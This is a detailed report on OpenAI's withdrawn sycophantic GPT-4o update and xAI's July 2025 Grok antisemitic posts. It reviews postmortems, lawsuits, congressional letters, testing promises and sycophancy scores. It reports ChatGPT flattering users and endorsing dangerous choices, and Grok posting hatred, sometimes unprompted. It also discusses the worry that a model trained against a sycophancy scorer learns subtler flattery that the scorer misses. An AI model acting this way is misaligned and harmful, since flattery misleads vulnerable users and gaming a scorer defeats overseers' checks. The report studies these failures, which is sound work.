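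Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, offered a rival explanation on X. He said the memory feature was at first meant to show people the profile ChatGPT had made of them. But users were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", he wrote, so the profiles had to be hidden, which led to "extreme sycophancy RLHF". The Decoder took this to mean that someone had decided to make the chatbot more agreeable. If he is right, OpenAI trained in some of the flattery on purpose and left this out of its explanation. But Parakhin did not work at OpenAI, he produced no document, and nothing that the employees who spoke to the newspaper said about HH matches his story. His account deserves little weight until somebody who trained the model confirms it.

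### Screenshots and tests

Users provided the first evidence against HH. One reported that after an hour of conversation the model "began insisting that I am a divine messenger from God". Others got it to praise a joke business that sold excrement on a stick and, allegedly, to support plans for terrorism. Screenshots may not show a user's standing instructions or earlier conversations, both of which can affect ChatGPT's answers, so a prankster could have told it to flatter him before asking the question. This doubt hardly matters for HH, because OpenAI acknowledged the pattern within days, but it matters much more for Grok, because xAI disputes what triggered Grok's behavior.

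Tests are a better way to find out how often a model flatters. Some existed well before April 2025, including one that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had developed in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts found it "astounding" that OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Their account makes the gap look slightly smaller than OpenAI's did, because employees said that work on sycophancy evaluations was already under way and that the company sped it up after HH.

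OpenAI had already withdrawn HH when Steven Adler, posting as sjadler, asked on 8 May whether ChatGPT was "actually fixed". Outsiders who tested ChatGPT that week were therefore testing the restored model, with whatever instructions OpenAI had given it. They could check the claim that this model was balanced, but not how bad HH had been or whether a sycophancy evaluation would have caught it before release. Only OpenAI could have run HH through the new tests and published its scores next to those of GG and the versions before it. That comparison, which neither post contains, would have shown whether OpenAI had a missing test or a deeper problem with how it weighed evidence.

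A Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, published in November 2025 and described by PPC Land, found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is a poor measure of flattery because many questions, such as whether ChatGPT can translate a letter, deserve a yes. To be evidence of sycophancy, the analysis would have to show how often the right answer was no, and how the ratio changed when OpenAI replaced one model with another.

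### Lawsuits and subpoenas

OpenAI took the risk that plaintiffs would quote its published admissions, and they have. The state of Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land, the complaint uses OpenAI's April 2025 statement that GPT-4o had drifted towards overly supportive answers. PPC Land calls this pattern "a designed feature", but OpenAI's statement does not support that, since the company was describing a mistake in how it had used feedback.

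Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further at his news conference, accusing the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about the product's dangers, Fortune (2026) reported. The complaint published by the Florida Attorney General also alleges that Altman "personally directed" the design, safety policies and deployment of ChatGPT. If the state could prove that for the April update, it would establish who decided to release HH, which OpenAI and the newspaper both left open. So far, the state has made only a general allegation.

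A private lawsuit bears more directly on the restored model. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns the chats between GPT-4o and Alice Carrier, who died at 24. It opens with "Trying Again Together", a title GPT-4o gave to some of those chats. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, the suit claims that the behaviour OpenAI admitted to in April 2025 was present, and more acute, throughout the months she used the product. That fits what the employees said about GG, but it is one side's claim, and a chatbot can be dangerous to a suicidal person for reasons other than flattery. Such a case can produce much better evidence than a screenshot, because the court can obtain complete, dated conversations and an expert can compare what the model wrote before, during and after HH.

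In June 2026 a group of states sent OpenAI a subpoena about user safety, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it would respond "constructively". eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026) counts 42 states and lists the chatbot's agreeable tone among the features they are examining. It also notes that a subpoena is a request for documents, not a verdict. If the request covers messages from spring 2025, investigators could quickly find out when the Slack channel was created.

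Eight further states sued on 14 October 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot could reinforce delusions, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders. Both the allegations Mint describes and Pusateri's reply are about ChatGPT in general. None of these filings has yet established a fact about the April update that OpenAI or its employees had not already supplied.

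### Posts that nobody had asked Grok to write

There are no interviews about Grok comparable to those in the New York Times, so the outside evidence against xAI's account consists mostly of Grok's posts. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users, and xAI's July thread blamed instructions that made the chatbot reinforce leanings users had already shown. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had brought antisemitism into conversations unprompted.

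This is a serious objection, because an explanation based on mirroring users works only if the thread already contained something hateful to mirror.

Clear counterexamples are hard to find. In the exchange about Hollywood films, Grok ended by naming Jewish executives, but it had been asked which group was responsible, a question regular X users would recognise as inviting that answer. In the Steinberg threads, users were angry at an account that had mocked dead children. Grok's instruction to match their tone would explain its anger, but not its remark about the surname. However, a message to Grok can also contain hidden text, and Grok could have found hateful posts elsewhere on X while composing its reply. A convincing counterexample therefore requires the whole thread, with no hidden text in it, and a record of what Grok had read.

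Very few outsiders can assemble that evidence, partly because xAI deleted many of Grok's posts. xAI was right to delete them, since they defamed and threatened real people, but the public was left with screenshots. The company could still replay the original threads, and says it did so to check its fix.

The gap in xAI's account is unlikely to be due to ignorance. The company had the threads and had studied them closely enough to isolate three lines out of eleven, so its engineers were in a good position to notice if some hateful replies came after harmless posts. More probably, xAI knew and left this out, though this is less certain than in the case of GG, where Altman's own words show what OpenAI knew. "User-triggered" may also just be loose wording by people who had looked mainly at the worst threads, which were full of neo-Nazis.

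xAI could resolve this with one figure. It could take the hateful replies that it deleted and count how many answered a thread in which nobody had yet written anything hateful. If its explanation is complete, the share should be close to zero. If it is a tenth or a quarter, then Grok was producing some of the hatred on its own.

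## Earlier assurances about testing and whether they were corrected

In early 2025, people who used ChatGPT or read Grok's replies could judge how OpenAI and xAI tested their chatbots only from what the companies published and what their chief executives posted on X. Few of these statements mentioned testing directly, but announcing an improved model leads people to think the company compared it with the old one.

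### OpenAI's rule against flattery

OpenAI published a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the rules for how its models should behave, on 11 April, thirteen days before it began releasing HH, the update it later withdrew. In a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", the company wrote that the assistant exists to help users, not to flatter them or agree with them all the time.

In one of its examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that breaks the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern. The acceptable answer praises the poem's details and then mentions that it departs from the pattern. The unacceptable answer gives similar praise but doesn't mention the pattern. A model that met a standard this strict would not have congratulated a user for stopping their medication.

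The rule alone is not an assurance about testing, because OpenAI warned in the same document that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A careful reader would have taken the rule as an aim, as The Decoder did with the February version. It reported that future models would aim to give more honest feedback and that it remained to be seen whether they would.

Two months earlier, however, OpenAI had announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (12 February 2025) that it had begun gathering difficult prompts to test how well its models followed "each principle in the Model Spec". Models generated the prompts and experts reviewed them. Preliminary results showed a significant improvement over its best system of May 2024, and OpenAI believed that most of the gain came from better training rather than changes to the rules. It said there was still significant room for growth,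 and it released the prompts to the public.

Anyone who read both documents could reasonably conclude that OpenAI tested its models for sycophancy, since avoiding it was one of the principles. OpenAI did not claim to run these tests before every release, but an outsider would expect a company that had built such tests to use them before releasing a new version. In May, OpenAI disclosed that no evaluation in its release process had tracked sycophancy.

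### What users could learn about an update

OpenAI describes its safety testing for big launches in system cards. For smaller updates to GPT-4o, users mainly had the release notes, a running list of changes on OpenAI's help site.

OpenAI was sometimes frank in the notes about their limits. In the entry for 12 August 2024, OpenAI (2025) wrote that, according to its experiments and users' comments, users "tend to prefer" the update. It said it could not specify exactly how the answers differed, because measuring and describing changes in a model's behaviour was still a research problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* recalls that OpenAI had described updating a model as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". OpenAI had thus told people, eight months before HH, that it judged updates partly by what users liked.

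The 27 March 2025 entry is probably about GG, the model OpenAI restored after withdrawing HH, since the New York Times dated GG to late March. OpenAI wrote that early testers found the model better at understanding what people meant, and that the company was curious whether users would agree. The entry did not mention flattery.

The 25 April entry on HH said that "subtle changes" had made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". According to the employees who spoke to the Times, OpenAI's tone team had complained that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. "More proactive" may be a favorable description of the same trait. OpenAI ended the entry with "we hope you agree!" and did not mention that some of its testers had doubts.

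This silence was a weaker assurance than it may seem, because none of OpenAI's entries on GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025 listed a known fault. Regular readers had little reason to expect a warning there, and the favourable wording reassured them more than the lack of one.

Altman's post on X that Friday, which said the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", reached far more people than a help page would, but it offered no evidence. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that OpenAI claimed better "vibes" and formatting but shared no new benchmark results, because such gains were hard to measure. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) asked which objective tests could support the claim.

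Altman reversed half of his earlier post within about 48 hours by complaining about the last couple of updates. He did not mention that post, but his followers could see that he had changed his mind.

In its release notes, OpenAI added an entry on 29 April saying it had withdrawn the update because of sycophancy, and later edited that entry to link to its longer postmortem of 2 May. It left the 25 April entry exactly as BGR had copied it on 28 April. Keeping old entries is good practice, but a short note under that entry's promise of "productive outcomes" would have told readers that the update was withdrawn.

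In its longer postmortem, OpenAI regretted that it "didn't proactively announce" the update. It may have meant that it didn't announce the update in advance, since Altman, its chief executive, posted about it on the second day of the release. But Altman did announce the update, and OpenAI's description of its mistake as saying too little did not address his claim that the update was an improvement.

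### The "white genocide" replies and xAI's three pledges

xAI's assurances were more specific than OpenAI's because it had made them after an earlier failure. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa with X users who had asked about other things. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match, and how often the television service HBO had changed its name. CNBC, the business news channel, got the same kind of reply from several accounts, as CNBC Africa reported.

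xAI explained itself on the evening of 15 May. Somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time the day before, directing Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not name the topic, just as it would later apologise for July's posts without using the word "antisemitic". Nor did it say who had made the change or what had happened to that person.

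Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI admitting that someone had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes. This was the second such episode that year, after a February edit that xAI also blamed on an employee.

xAI then made three pledges, and Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* quotes much of the wording:

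- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".
- It would add checks "to ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review".
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

xAI said it hoped that publishing the prompts would "strengthen your trust in Grok". The pledges were assurances in the full sense, since xAI made them to restore confidence and they described particular checks. The day xAI made them, Altman had posted that he was sure it would "provide a full and transparent explanation soon". He was being sarcastic, though his own company had published its second account of the flattering update only two weeks earlier.

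On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". This was a much vaguer assurance. It implied that somebody had compared the new answers with the old ones and preferred the new ones, but not that anyone had tested Grok for hate speech.

### How the pledges held on 7 July

Going by xAI's own account, the code update of 7 July broke the company's May promise of review, at least in substance. The old instructions came back "unexpectedly", so nobody can have reviewed the full prompt Grok was about to receive. The update did not break the promise's literal wording, which covered employees who modified "the prompt" and not those who modified code, but nobody reading it in May would have drawn that distinction.

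xAI also did not keep its promise to show the public every change to the prompt. Willison found that the line about offending people is missing from the history of published prompts. The technology blogger Gruber (2025) observed that publishing prompts had been xAI's main "trust us" argument after May, and concluded that the company did not publish all of them. xAI may have stopped using the old lines before it began publishing, which would explain why the history lacks them. But when they returned on 7 July, the prompt changed and the public could not see the change.

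Even so, xAI was more open about its prompts than OpenAI. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), an outside assessment of AI companies, credited xAI with regularly publishing Grok's prompts and found no such openness at OpenAI. This is one reason to judge a broken pledge to publish every prompt less harshly than the table below might suggest, since a company that publishes none can't break such a pledge.

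The monitoring team's performance is harder to judge, because a team may well have been on duty during the delay of at least three hours on 8 July but not had the authority to switch off the account.

### Questions from Congress

Members of the US Congress asked Musk the missing questions in two letters. Representatives Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer led the first, which Gottheimer's office released on 11 July. The members asked what xAI had recently changed in Grok, why, and what result it intended, according to Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025). They also asked what safeguards had been in place, and why a reasonable observer should not conclude that the posts reflected biases in Grok's training data.

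Senators Jacky Rosen, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, led the second letter, dated 21 July. Twelve other senators and two representatives signed it, and the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper (2025) published the full text. The signatories focused more on testing, asking which safety evaluations xAI completes before it releases updates to Grok and whether any measure the risk that the model will promote antisemitism or violence against Jews. They also asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the updates of 14 May and 4 July. They quoted the May pledge about review and asked which checks the company had actually introduced.

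Their fifth question was whether the evaluations before those two updates had shown any sign that Grok might become antisemitic, and if so, why xAI had released the update anyway. In May, OpenAI had volunteered similar information about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, disclosing its testers' doubts and why it launched despite them.

The question covered updates of 14 May and 4 July, but xAI blamed code that went live on 7 July. A company that wanted to avoid the issue could have truthfully replied that nobody saw warning signs before 4 July, without mentioning the later change. xAI could have easily answered the part about the May update. It said an employee had evaded the review, so there may have been no evaluation to reveal a warning sign.

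xAI does not seem to have answered. The signatories gave it until 11 August, though the text in Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Colleagues Demand Answers about Grok’s Blatant Antisemitic Language on X* (2025) has 8 August. Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* got no immediate comment from the company. Later in 2025, at a Senate committee hearing, Rosen told the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions". Her remark appears in Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit to Not Using*.

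Rosen said this while attacking the government's use of Grok, and her words could describe either no reply or an evasive one. But she had led the letter, so she would know whether it got an answer. Wagenheim reports in *Senate Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI* that xAI responded to the lawmakers' earlier concerns by releasing an updated chatbot. The senators could not learn from that update what xAI had known about the earlier version.

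### "A bug, plain and simple"

In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, replied to the House members in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained and quoted at length. Lim repeated the July explanation that old instructions had made Grok copy the tone of extremist posts. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" that "deviated sharply from the rigorous processes we employ". She also said that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before it updates Grok.

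Lim wrote that the incident had involved "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning". If she was right, retraining did not trigger the failure. The July thread had said only that the cause was independent of the model, which left it unclear whether xAI had retrained Grok before the posts.

The House members had asked whether Grok's training had given it the biases in its posts. Lim replied that xAI had not altered the training, which does not answer the question, because a model can carry a bias for months before an instruction brings it out. Lim described the model as "designed to stick strongly to core beliefs of neutrality", a month after Musk had complained of "too much garbage" in it.

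The letter also described the cause differently. In July, xAI wrote that a code update had triggered an unintended action, whereas Lim wrote of "an unintended update". If she meant this literally, somebody released code that nobody had meant to release, which would be a more basic failure of control than an approved change with a surprising side effect. The wording may just be loose, but the House members had asked what had changed and why, and the two accounts differ on that.

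The phrase "deviated sharply" from xAI's processes is also ambiguous. It could mean that Grok's posts fell short of the company's standards, which was already widely known, or that the update skipped the usual checks, which xAI had not admitted in July. The second reading is hard to reconcile with Lim's other claim, that xAI evaluates Grok extensively before every update. Either xAI evaluated this update and she needed to explain why the evaluation found nothing, or it didn't and her claim needed an exception. The words "before any updates" are Jewish Insider's paraphrase, so her own sentence may have been narrower.

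Jewish Insider's long quotations contain no explanation of what xAI had improved by 4 July, although the members had quoted Musk's announcement to the company. They also do not explain the purpose of the 7 July update. By then xAI had had a month to investigate, so it could not claim that it was too early to tell.

Suozzi said he was encouraged by "such [a] thorough response" and warned that AI companies racing to build the most successful product must guard against bigoted output.

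### Nine assurances and what became of them

The table gives each assurance one of four verdicts. "Corrected" means the company withdrew the claim and said what was wrong with it. "Narrowed" means it published facts that limit the claim but didn't withdraw it. "Repeated" means it made much the same claim again, and "not addressed" means it said nothing more about the claim.

| Earlier assurance | What the incident showed | What the company's account said | Verdict |
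|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 12 February: it is gathering prompts to test each principle of the Model Spec, which forbids sycophancy | No test in the release process tracked sycophancy | Its tests were not broad or deep enough | Narrowed |
| OpenAI, in general: system cards describe its safety testing for big launches | It released an update that endorsed dangerous choices | Tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users | Narrowed |
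| OpenAI, 27 March: early testers liked the new version, probably GG | Altman called the last couple of updates too flattering | The restored version was "more balanced" | Not addressed |
| Altman, 25 April: the update improved intelligence and personality | The new personality flattered users | Altman, 27 April: the personality had become too sycophantic | Corrected, for personality |
| OpenAI, 25 April: release notes promise subtle changes and mention no doubts | Some testers had felt that something was off | The notes had too little information about the changes | Narrowed |
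| xAI, May: employees cannot change the prompt without review | A code update added old instructions "unexpectedly" | July: "standard procedures"; August: "extensive evaluations" | Repeated |
| xAI, May: the public can review every prompt change | The line about offending people was never among the published prompts | xAI would publish the new prompt | Repeated |
| xAI, May: a team monitors Grok around the clock | Grok kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed | August: xAI relies on "ongoing monitoring" | Repeated |
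| Musk, 4 July: xAI has improved Grok significantly | Four days later Grok praised Hitler | Nothing about what the improvement was | Not addressed |

The only clear correction is Altman's, which concerns how the model behaved. Neither company withdrew a claim about how it tests. The verdict on GG is the most debatable, because OpenAI could say that Altman's post covered both updates. But he did not say which updates he meant, and OpenAI treated GG as the solution in its postmortems.

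Musk's announcement promised so little that xAI's silence about it matters mainly because it hides a possible cause. The pledge of review matters much more because it was specific, xAI had made it after a similar failure, and by August the company had replaced it with a broader claim in a letter to members of Congress.

### Whether xAI's tests covered only the model

xAI has a possible defence of that broader claim. Its evaluations may really be extensive but apply to the model, while the fault was in what Lim called the "integration layer", the code that connects the model to X. On this view her statement about evaluations was true, the July failure was outside its scope, and xAI had nothing to correct.

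Software companies often test a component thoroughly but miss faults in the code around it. xAI's account of the fault fits the defence well, because the old lines came from that surrounding code.

But the defence conflicts with xAI's July description of its procedures, which included a test of the whole @grok system with its special prompt. xAI introduced that description as the way it evaluates changes to Grok before releasing them on X, so it covers the 7 July release even if that contained only new code and not a new model.

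The failure in May came from an employee's change to Grok's instructions, not from the model's training, and xAI responded with promises about instructions. Anyone who read those promises would have believed that xAI was watching for this danger and that the prompts on GitHub were all of Grok's instructions. They could not have known that separate code could add eleven more lines.

The distinction does not help the user, as the invented app company Linden shows. Suppose a pharmacist did check every version of Linden's app, but the app fetched its dosage instructions from a server that no pharmacist ever looked at. The statement "A pharmacist checks every update to the app" would be accurate, but a customer who received the wrong dose would still have been misled, because customers care about the instructions on their screen and cannot tell which computer supplied them.

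People on X likewise deal with the @grok account, not with a language model alone. Lim separated the two carefully when explaining the cause, but less carefully when describing the evaluations, at least as Jewish Insider reports it. If xAI's tests did stop at the model, the company could have told the House members that it promised in May that nobody could change Grok's prompt without review, and that a code update on 7 July changed the prompt because the review did not cover that code. Until xAI says something like this, the defence is a guess.

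### Whether OpenAI corrected a claim or described a gap

OpenAI's admission that it had no release test for sycophancy looks more like a correction than anything xAI wrote, since users might have assumed such a test existed. But OpenAI presented the missing test as a gap in its process and did not mention that in February it had claimed to be gathering tests for each principle in the Model Spec.

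The two statements can be consistent in several ways. OpenAI had only "begun gathering" its prompts, so the set may not have covered sycophancy yet. It may have covered sycophancy, but OpenAI may have used it only to track progress between generations of models, not to decide whether to release them. Or OpenAI may have run the prompts on HH and looked only at the overall score. In an invented example where the set has 50 principles with 20 prompts each, a model that fails every prompt on sycophancy and passes all the others would still score 98%. OpenAI did report that its offline tests of behaviour "generally looked good".

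These possibilities matter to users because the Model Spec contains many other rules, including one against white lies. In OpenAI's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. If OpenAI did not use the February prompts in its release process, it may never have checked this rule before an update either. If it did use them and the overall score hid the failure, OpenAI had the evidence against HH and did not look at it closely enough.

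OpenAI partly acknowledged the wider problem. It wrote that stating its goals "isn't enough on its own" and that they need strong evaluations behind them. It had extensive evaluations for safety and for which instructions take priority when they conflict, and was working on areas it did not yet cover. Readers can infer that much of the Model Spec had no strong evaluation, but they can't tell which parts.

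This was arguably enough. The February claim was cautious, few of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had probably read it, and companies would publish fewer postmortems if they first had to check every old blog post. OpenAI also disclosed the most useful fact, that nobody had been checking releases for flattery.

Still, the February post was OpenAI's most direct public claim about testing this kind of behaviour, and it was less than three months old. Both postmortems linked to the Model Spec, so the people drafting them had it in mind. OpenAI described a gap but did not correct the claim. To correct it, the company would have needed to list the Model Spec's principles and mark those it had tested before releasing HH.

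## Promised changes to testing and what followed

After their incidents, both companies promised to test their chatbots differently. People rely on such promises when they decide whether to trust the next version. Outsiders can hold a company to some of them, but a company could break others without anyone noticing.

### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise names an action, sets a date or triggering event, and produces evidence that outsiders can see. If Harrow, the invented maker of the medication app, promised to publish its testers' objections with every release, the promise would meet all three requirements. A promise that a manager would read the objections before every release would name an action and a trigger, but customers could not see whether the manager had read them.

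In February 2025, xAI published a draft of its risk management framework (xAI, 2025), which describes the dangers xAI tests for and the results it will accept. The company planned to release an updated version "within three months", but the next version is dated 20 August, six months after the draft.

The table applies the three requirements to the main promises in OpenAI's two posts, xAI's July thread and its August letter to members of Congress.

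| Promise | Named action | Date or trigger | Evidence outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B results look good | Yes | Every launch | No |
| OpenAI: let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch | Yes | "In some cases" | Yes, if it happens |
| OpenAI: test for sycophancy before release | Yes | Every release | Only if OpenAI publishes scores |
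| OpenAI: announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Yes | Every update | Yes |
| OpenAI: offer several default personalities | Yes | None | Yes |
| xAI: publish the Grok account's new prompt | Yes | None | Yes |
| xAI: add pre-release testing | Vague | Every release | No |
| xAI: rebuild the system to prevent further abuse | Vague | None | Only if it fails |

Only OpenAI's promise to announce updates meets all three requirements. Three promises had no date, but the companies publicly kept two of them. Reporters were reading the Grok account's revised prompt soon after xAI's apology, and by November 2025 ChatGPT users could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

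### OpenAI's sycophancy scores

OpenAI published sycophancy scores in its *GPT-5 System Card* on 7 August 2025, about three months after it withdrew HH. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default and combines a fast model for most questions with a slower "thinking" model for harder ones. OpenAI tested both models, and the latest version of GPT-4o, on a fixed set of messages that resemble real conversations and could prompt flattery.

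| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, thinking model | 0.040 |

The fast model's sycophancy score on the fixed test is 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These results are fairly close to the fixed test's, which suggests that the test reflects what happens in real conversations. OpenAI also used A/B testing better than it had in April, because it measured sycophancy directly instead of whether users liked the answers.

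OpenAI did not publish the rates behind those percentages, so a 75% fall could be from 8% of answers to 2% or from 0.8% to 0.2%. It also did not give a score for HH on the fixed test. A score of 0.60 would have made the problem easy to detect. But if HH had scored 0.16, hardly worse than the version of GPT-4o in use in August, OpenAI would probably have launched it again unless someone had listened to the testers.

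OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal, so the model learned to avoid whatever the scorer recognises. If the scorer detects "What a brilliant question!" but misses a model quietly dropping its objections, training removes the praise but the model still drops its objections. A test that uses the same scorer would then show success. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the card, calls subtler flattery a large improvement in the short term but raises the concern that users will stop noticing it. OpenAI did not say whether the published scores came from the scorer it had used in training.

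Outside tests give some support, though they concern mental health more than flattery. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a US organisation that advises families about media, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT's users with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but still poor at handling feelings of addiction to chatbots.

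The system card also makes clear, as OpenAI's May posts did not, that the company adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production" when it withdrew HH. The restored model, GG, therefore ran with instructions meant to restrain it. But OpenAI adds that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training changes. It had thus applied the weaker remedy to a model that its chief executive had already called too flattering. In August, the latest GPT-4o still scored nearly three times as high on sycophancy as its successor.

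### Smaller updates and the end of GPT-4o

Soon after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. In a notice that a user copied into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its developer forum, OpenAI wrote that the changes were subtle and that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy" compared with the previous personality. This was much closer to what it had promised in May than the release notes for HH were. OpenAI announced a small change and mentioned a test for sycophancy, but the quoted notice contains no score and no known limitations. The user who posted it complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in answers where it had not before.

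On 3 October, OpenAI released a larger update intended to help ChatGPT recognise people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, more than three weeks after releasing the update. This did not break its May promise, which set no timing for publishing evaluations, but users could not see the results before the update reached them.

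In May 2025, OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process. By the time it released GPT-5.1 that November, it had added checks for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion, psychosis and mania to its standard pre-release tests.

Later cards are also more precise about what OpenAI tested. In the card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI states that it tested the version shipped on 26 February 2026. It also warns that scores for older models may differ from those in earlier cards, so figures from different cards cannot simply be compared. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used conversations resembling real traffic to estimate how often the model would give answers that its rules forbid. It warned that these estimates could become outdated, and it expected the real rates to be lower because the estimates left out its other safeguards. A similar estimate for sycophancy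 would provide the underlying rate that the GPT-5 card lacks.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but restored the older model for paying subscribers when users protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had grown attached to GPT-4o's people-pleasing style. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

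OpenAI explained that its newer models had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most users could not choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI wrote that some of them preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The announcement did not mention sycophancy, although in OpenAI's own August test the latest GPT-4o had been far more sycophantic than its replacement.

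The notice was otherwise clear and gave users 15 days' warning. But someone who had relied on GPT-4o for advice would learn from it that the model was unpopular, but not that OpenAI had measured a fault in it.

### Whether OpenAI would now block a launch

OpenAI's promise to block launches over bad behaviour is the most relevant to the April failure and the only one that nobody outside the company can check. Users never see a blocked model, and testers' objections stay inside the company.

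OpenAI could fix this with little effort by publishing, with each update, how many expert testers it used, how many objected, what they objected to, and why it launched anyway, without naming anyone.

OpenAI wrote that it planned to introduce an alpha phase "in some cases". People invited to try an unfinished model could confirm that the phase exists, but a lack of invitations would not show that OpenAI had broken its word.

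Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's promise to block launches came under pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo does not show that anyone released a model over testers' objections, but a team with that goal has a reason to trust data on how often users return, which had helped persuade OpenAI to launch the GPT-4o update HH in April.

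OpenAI also launched GPT-5 despite a bad test result. According to the GPT-5 card, the fast model was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech on one test. OpenAI disclosed this weakness at launch, which it had failed to do with HH. It also pointed out that another of its models performed about as badly, and promised to improve the result. A poor score therefore does not automatically stop a release, and OpenAI has not published how poor a score would have to be to do so.

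### Grok's published prompts

xAI's promise to publish the Grok account's new prompt was easy to check and xAI kept it. A few days after its apology, it also published its changes to Grok 4's prompt, and Willison noticed that it later added the words "even when asked" to one instruction.

xAI's published prompts have not always been current, though. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical essay, notes that xAI apparently added instructions against misuse in late August 2025 and published them only later. Readers of the published prompts also can't tell whether Grok is receiving other instructions, like those that caused the July failure. Users could coax the current prompt out of Grok and compare it with the published one, but a mismatch would prove little by itself because a chatbot may misquote its instructions.

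### What xAI's model cards measured

xAI never specified the extra tests it promised, so outsiders can judge them only from its model cards, its equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks later.

In that card, xAI reports results for the versions of Grok 4 "now available to our customers", so the results do not show what xAI knew before launch. It tested the website version and the version it sells to developers, but not the public account on X, where the July failure happened.

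The timing of xAI's model cards then improved. *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) states that xAI tested the model's behaviour before release. The Decoder reports that xAI published the Grok 4.1 card alongside the model in November.

Most of xAI's sycophancy results come from a test that Anthropic researchers had published. The tester asks a factual question, adds a wrong suggestion, for instance that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen, and checks whether the model accepts the suggestion. In a second test, xAI gives the model two versions of the same conversation, one with a user who believes in aliens and one with a user who does not, and counts how often the two answers differ substantially.

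| Model and date of card | Gave in to a wrong suggestion | Answer depended on the user's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0.07 | 0.36 (published in April 2026) |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 0.19 when reasoning first, 0.23 without | Not reported |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0.04 as one agent, 0.03 as several | 0.35 as one agent, 0.38 as several |

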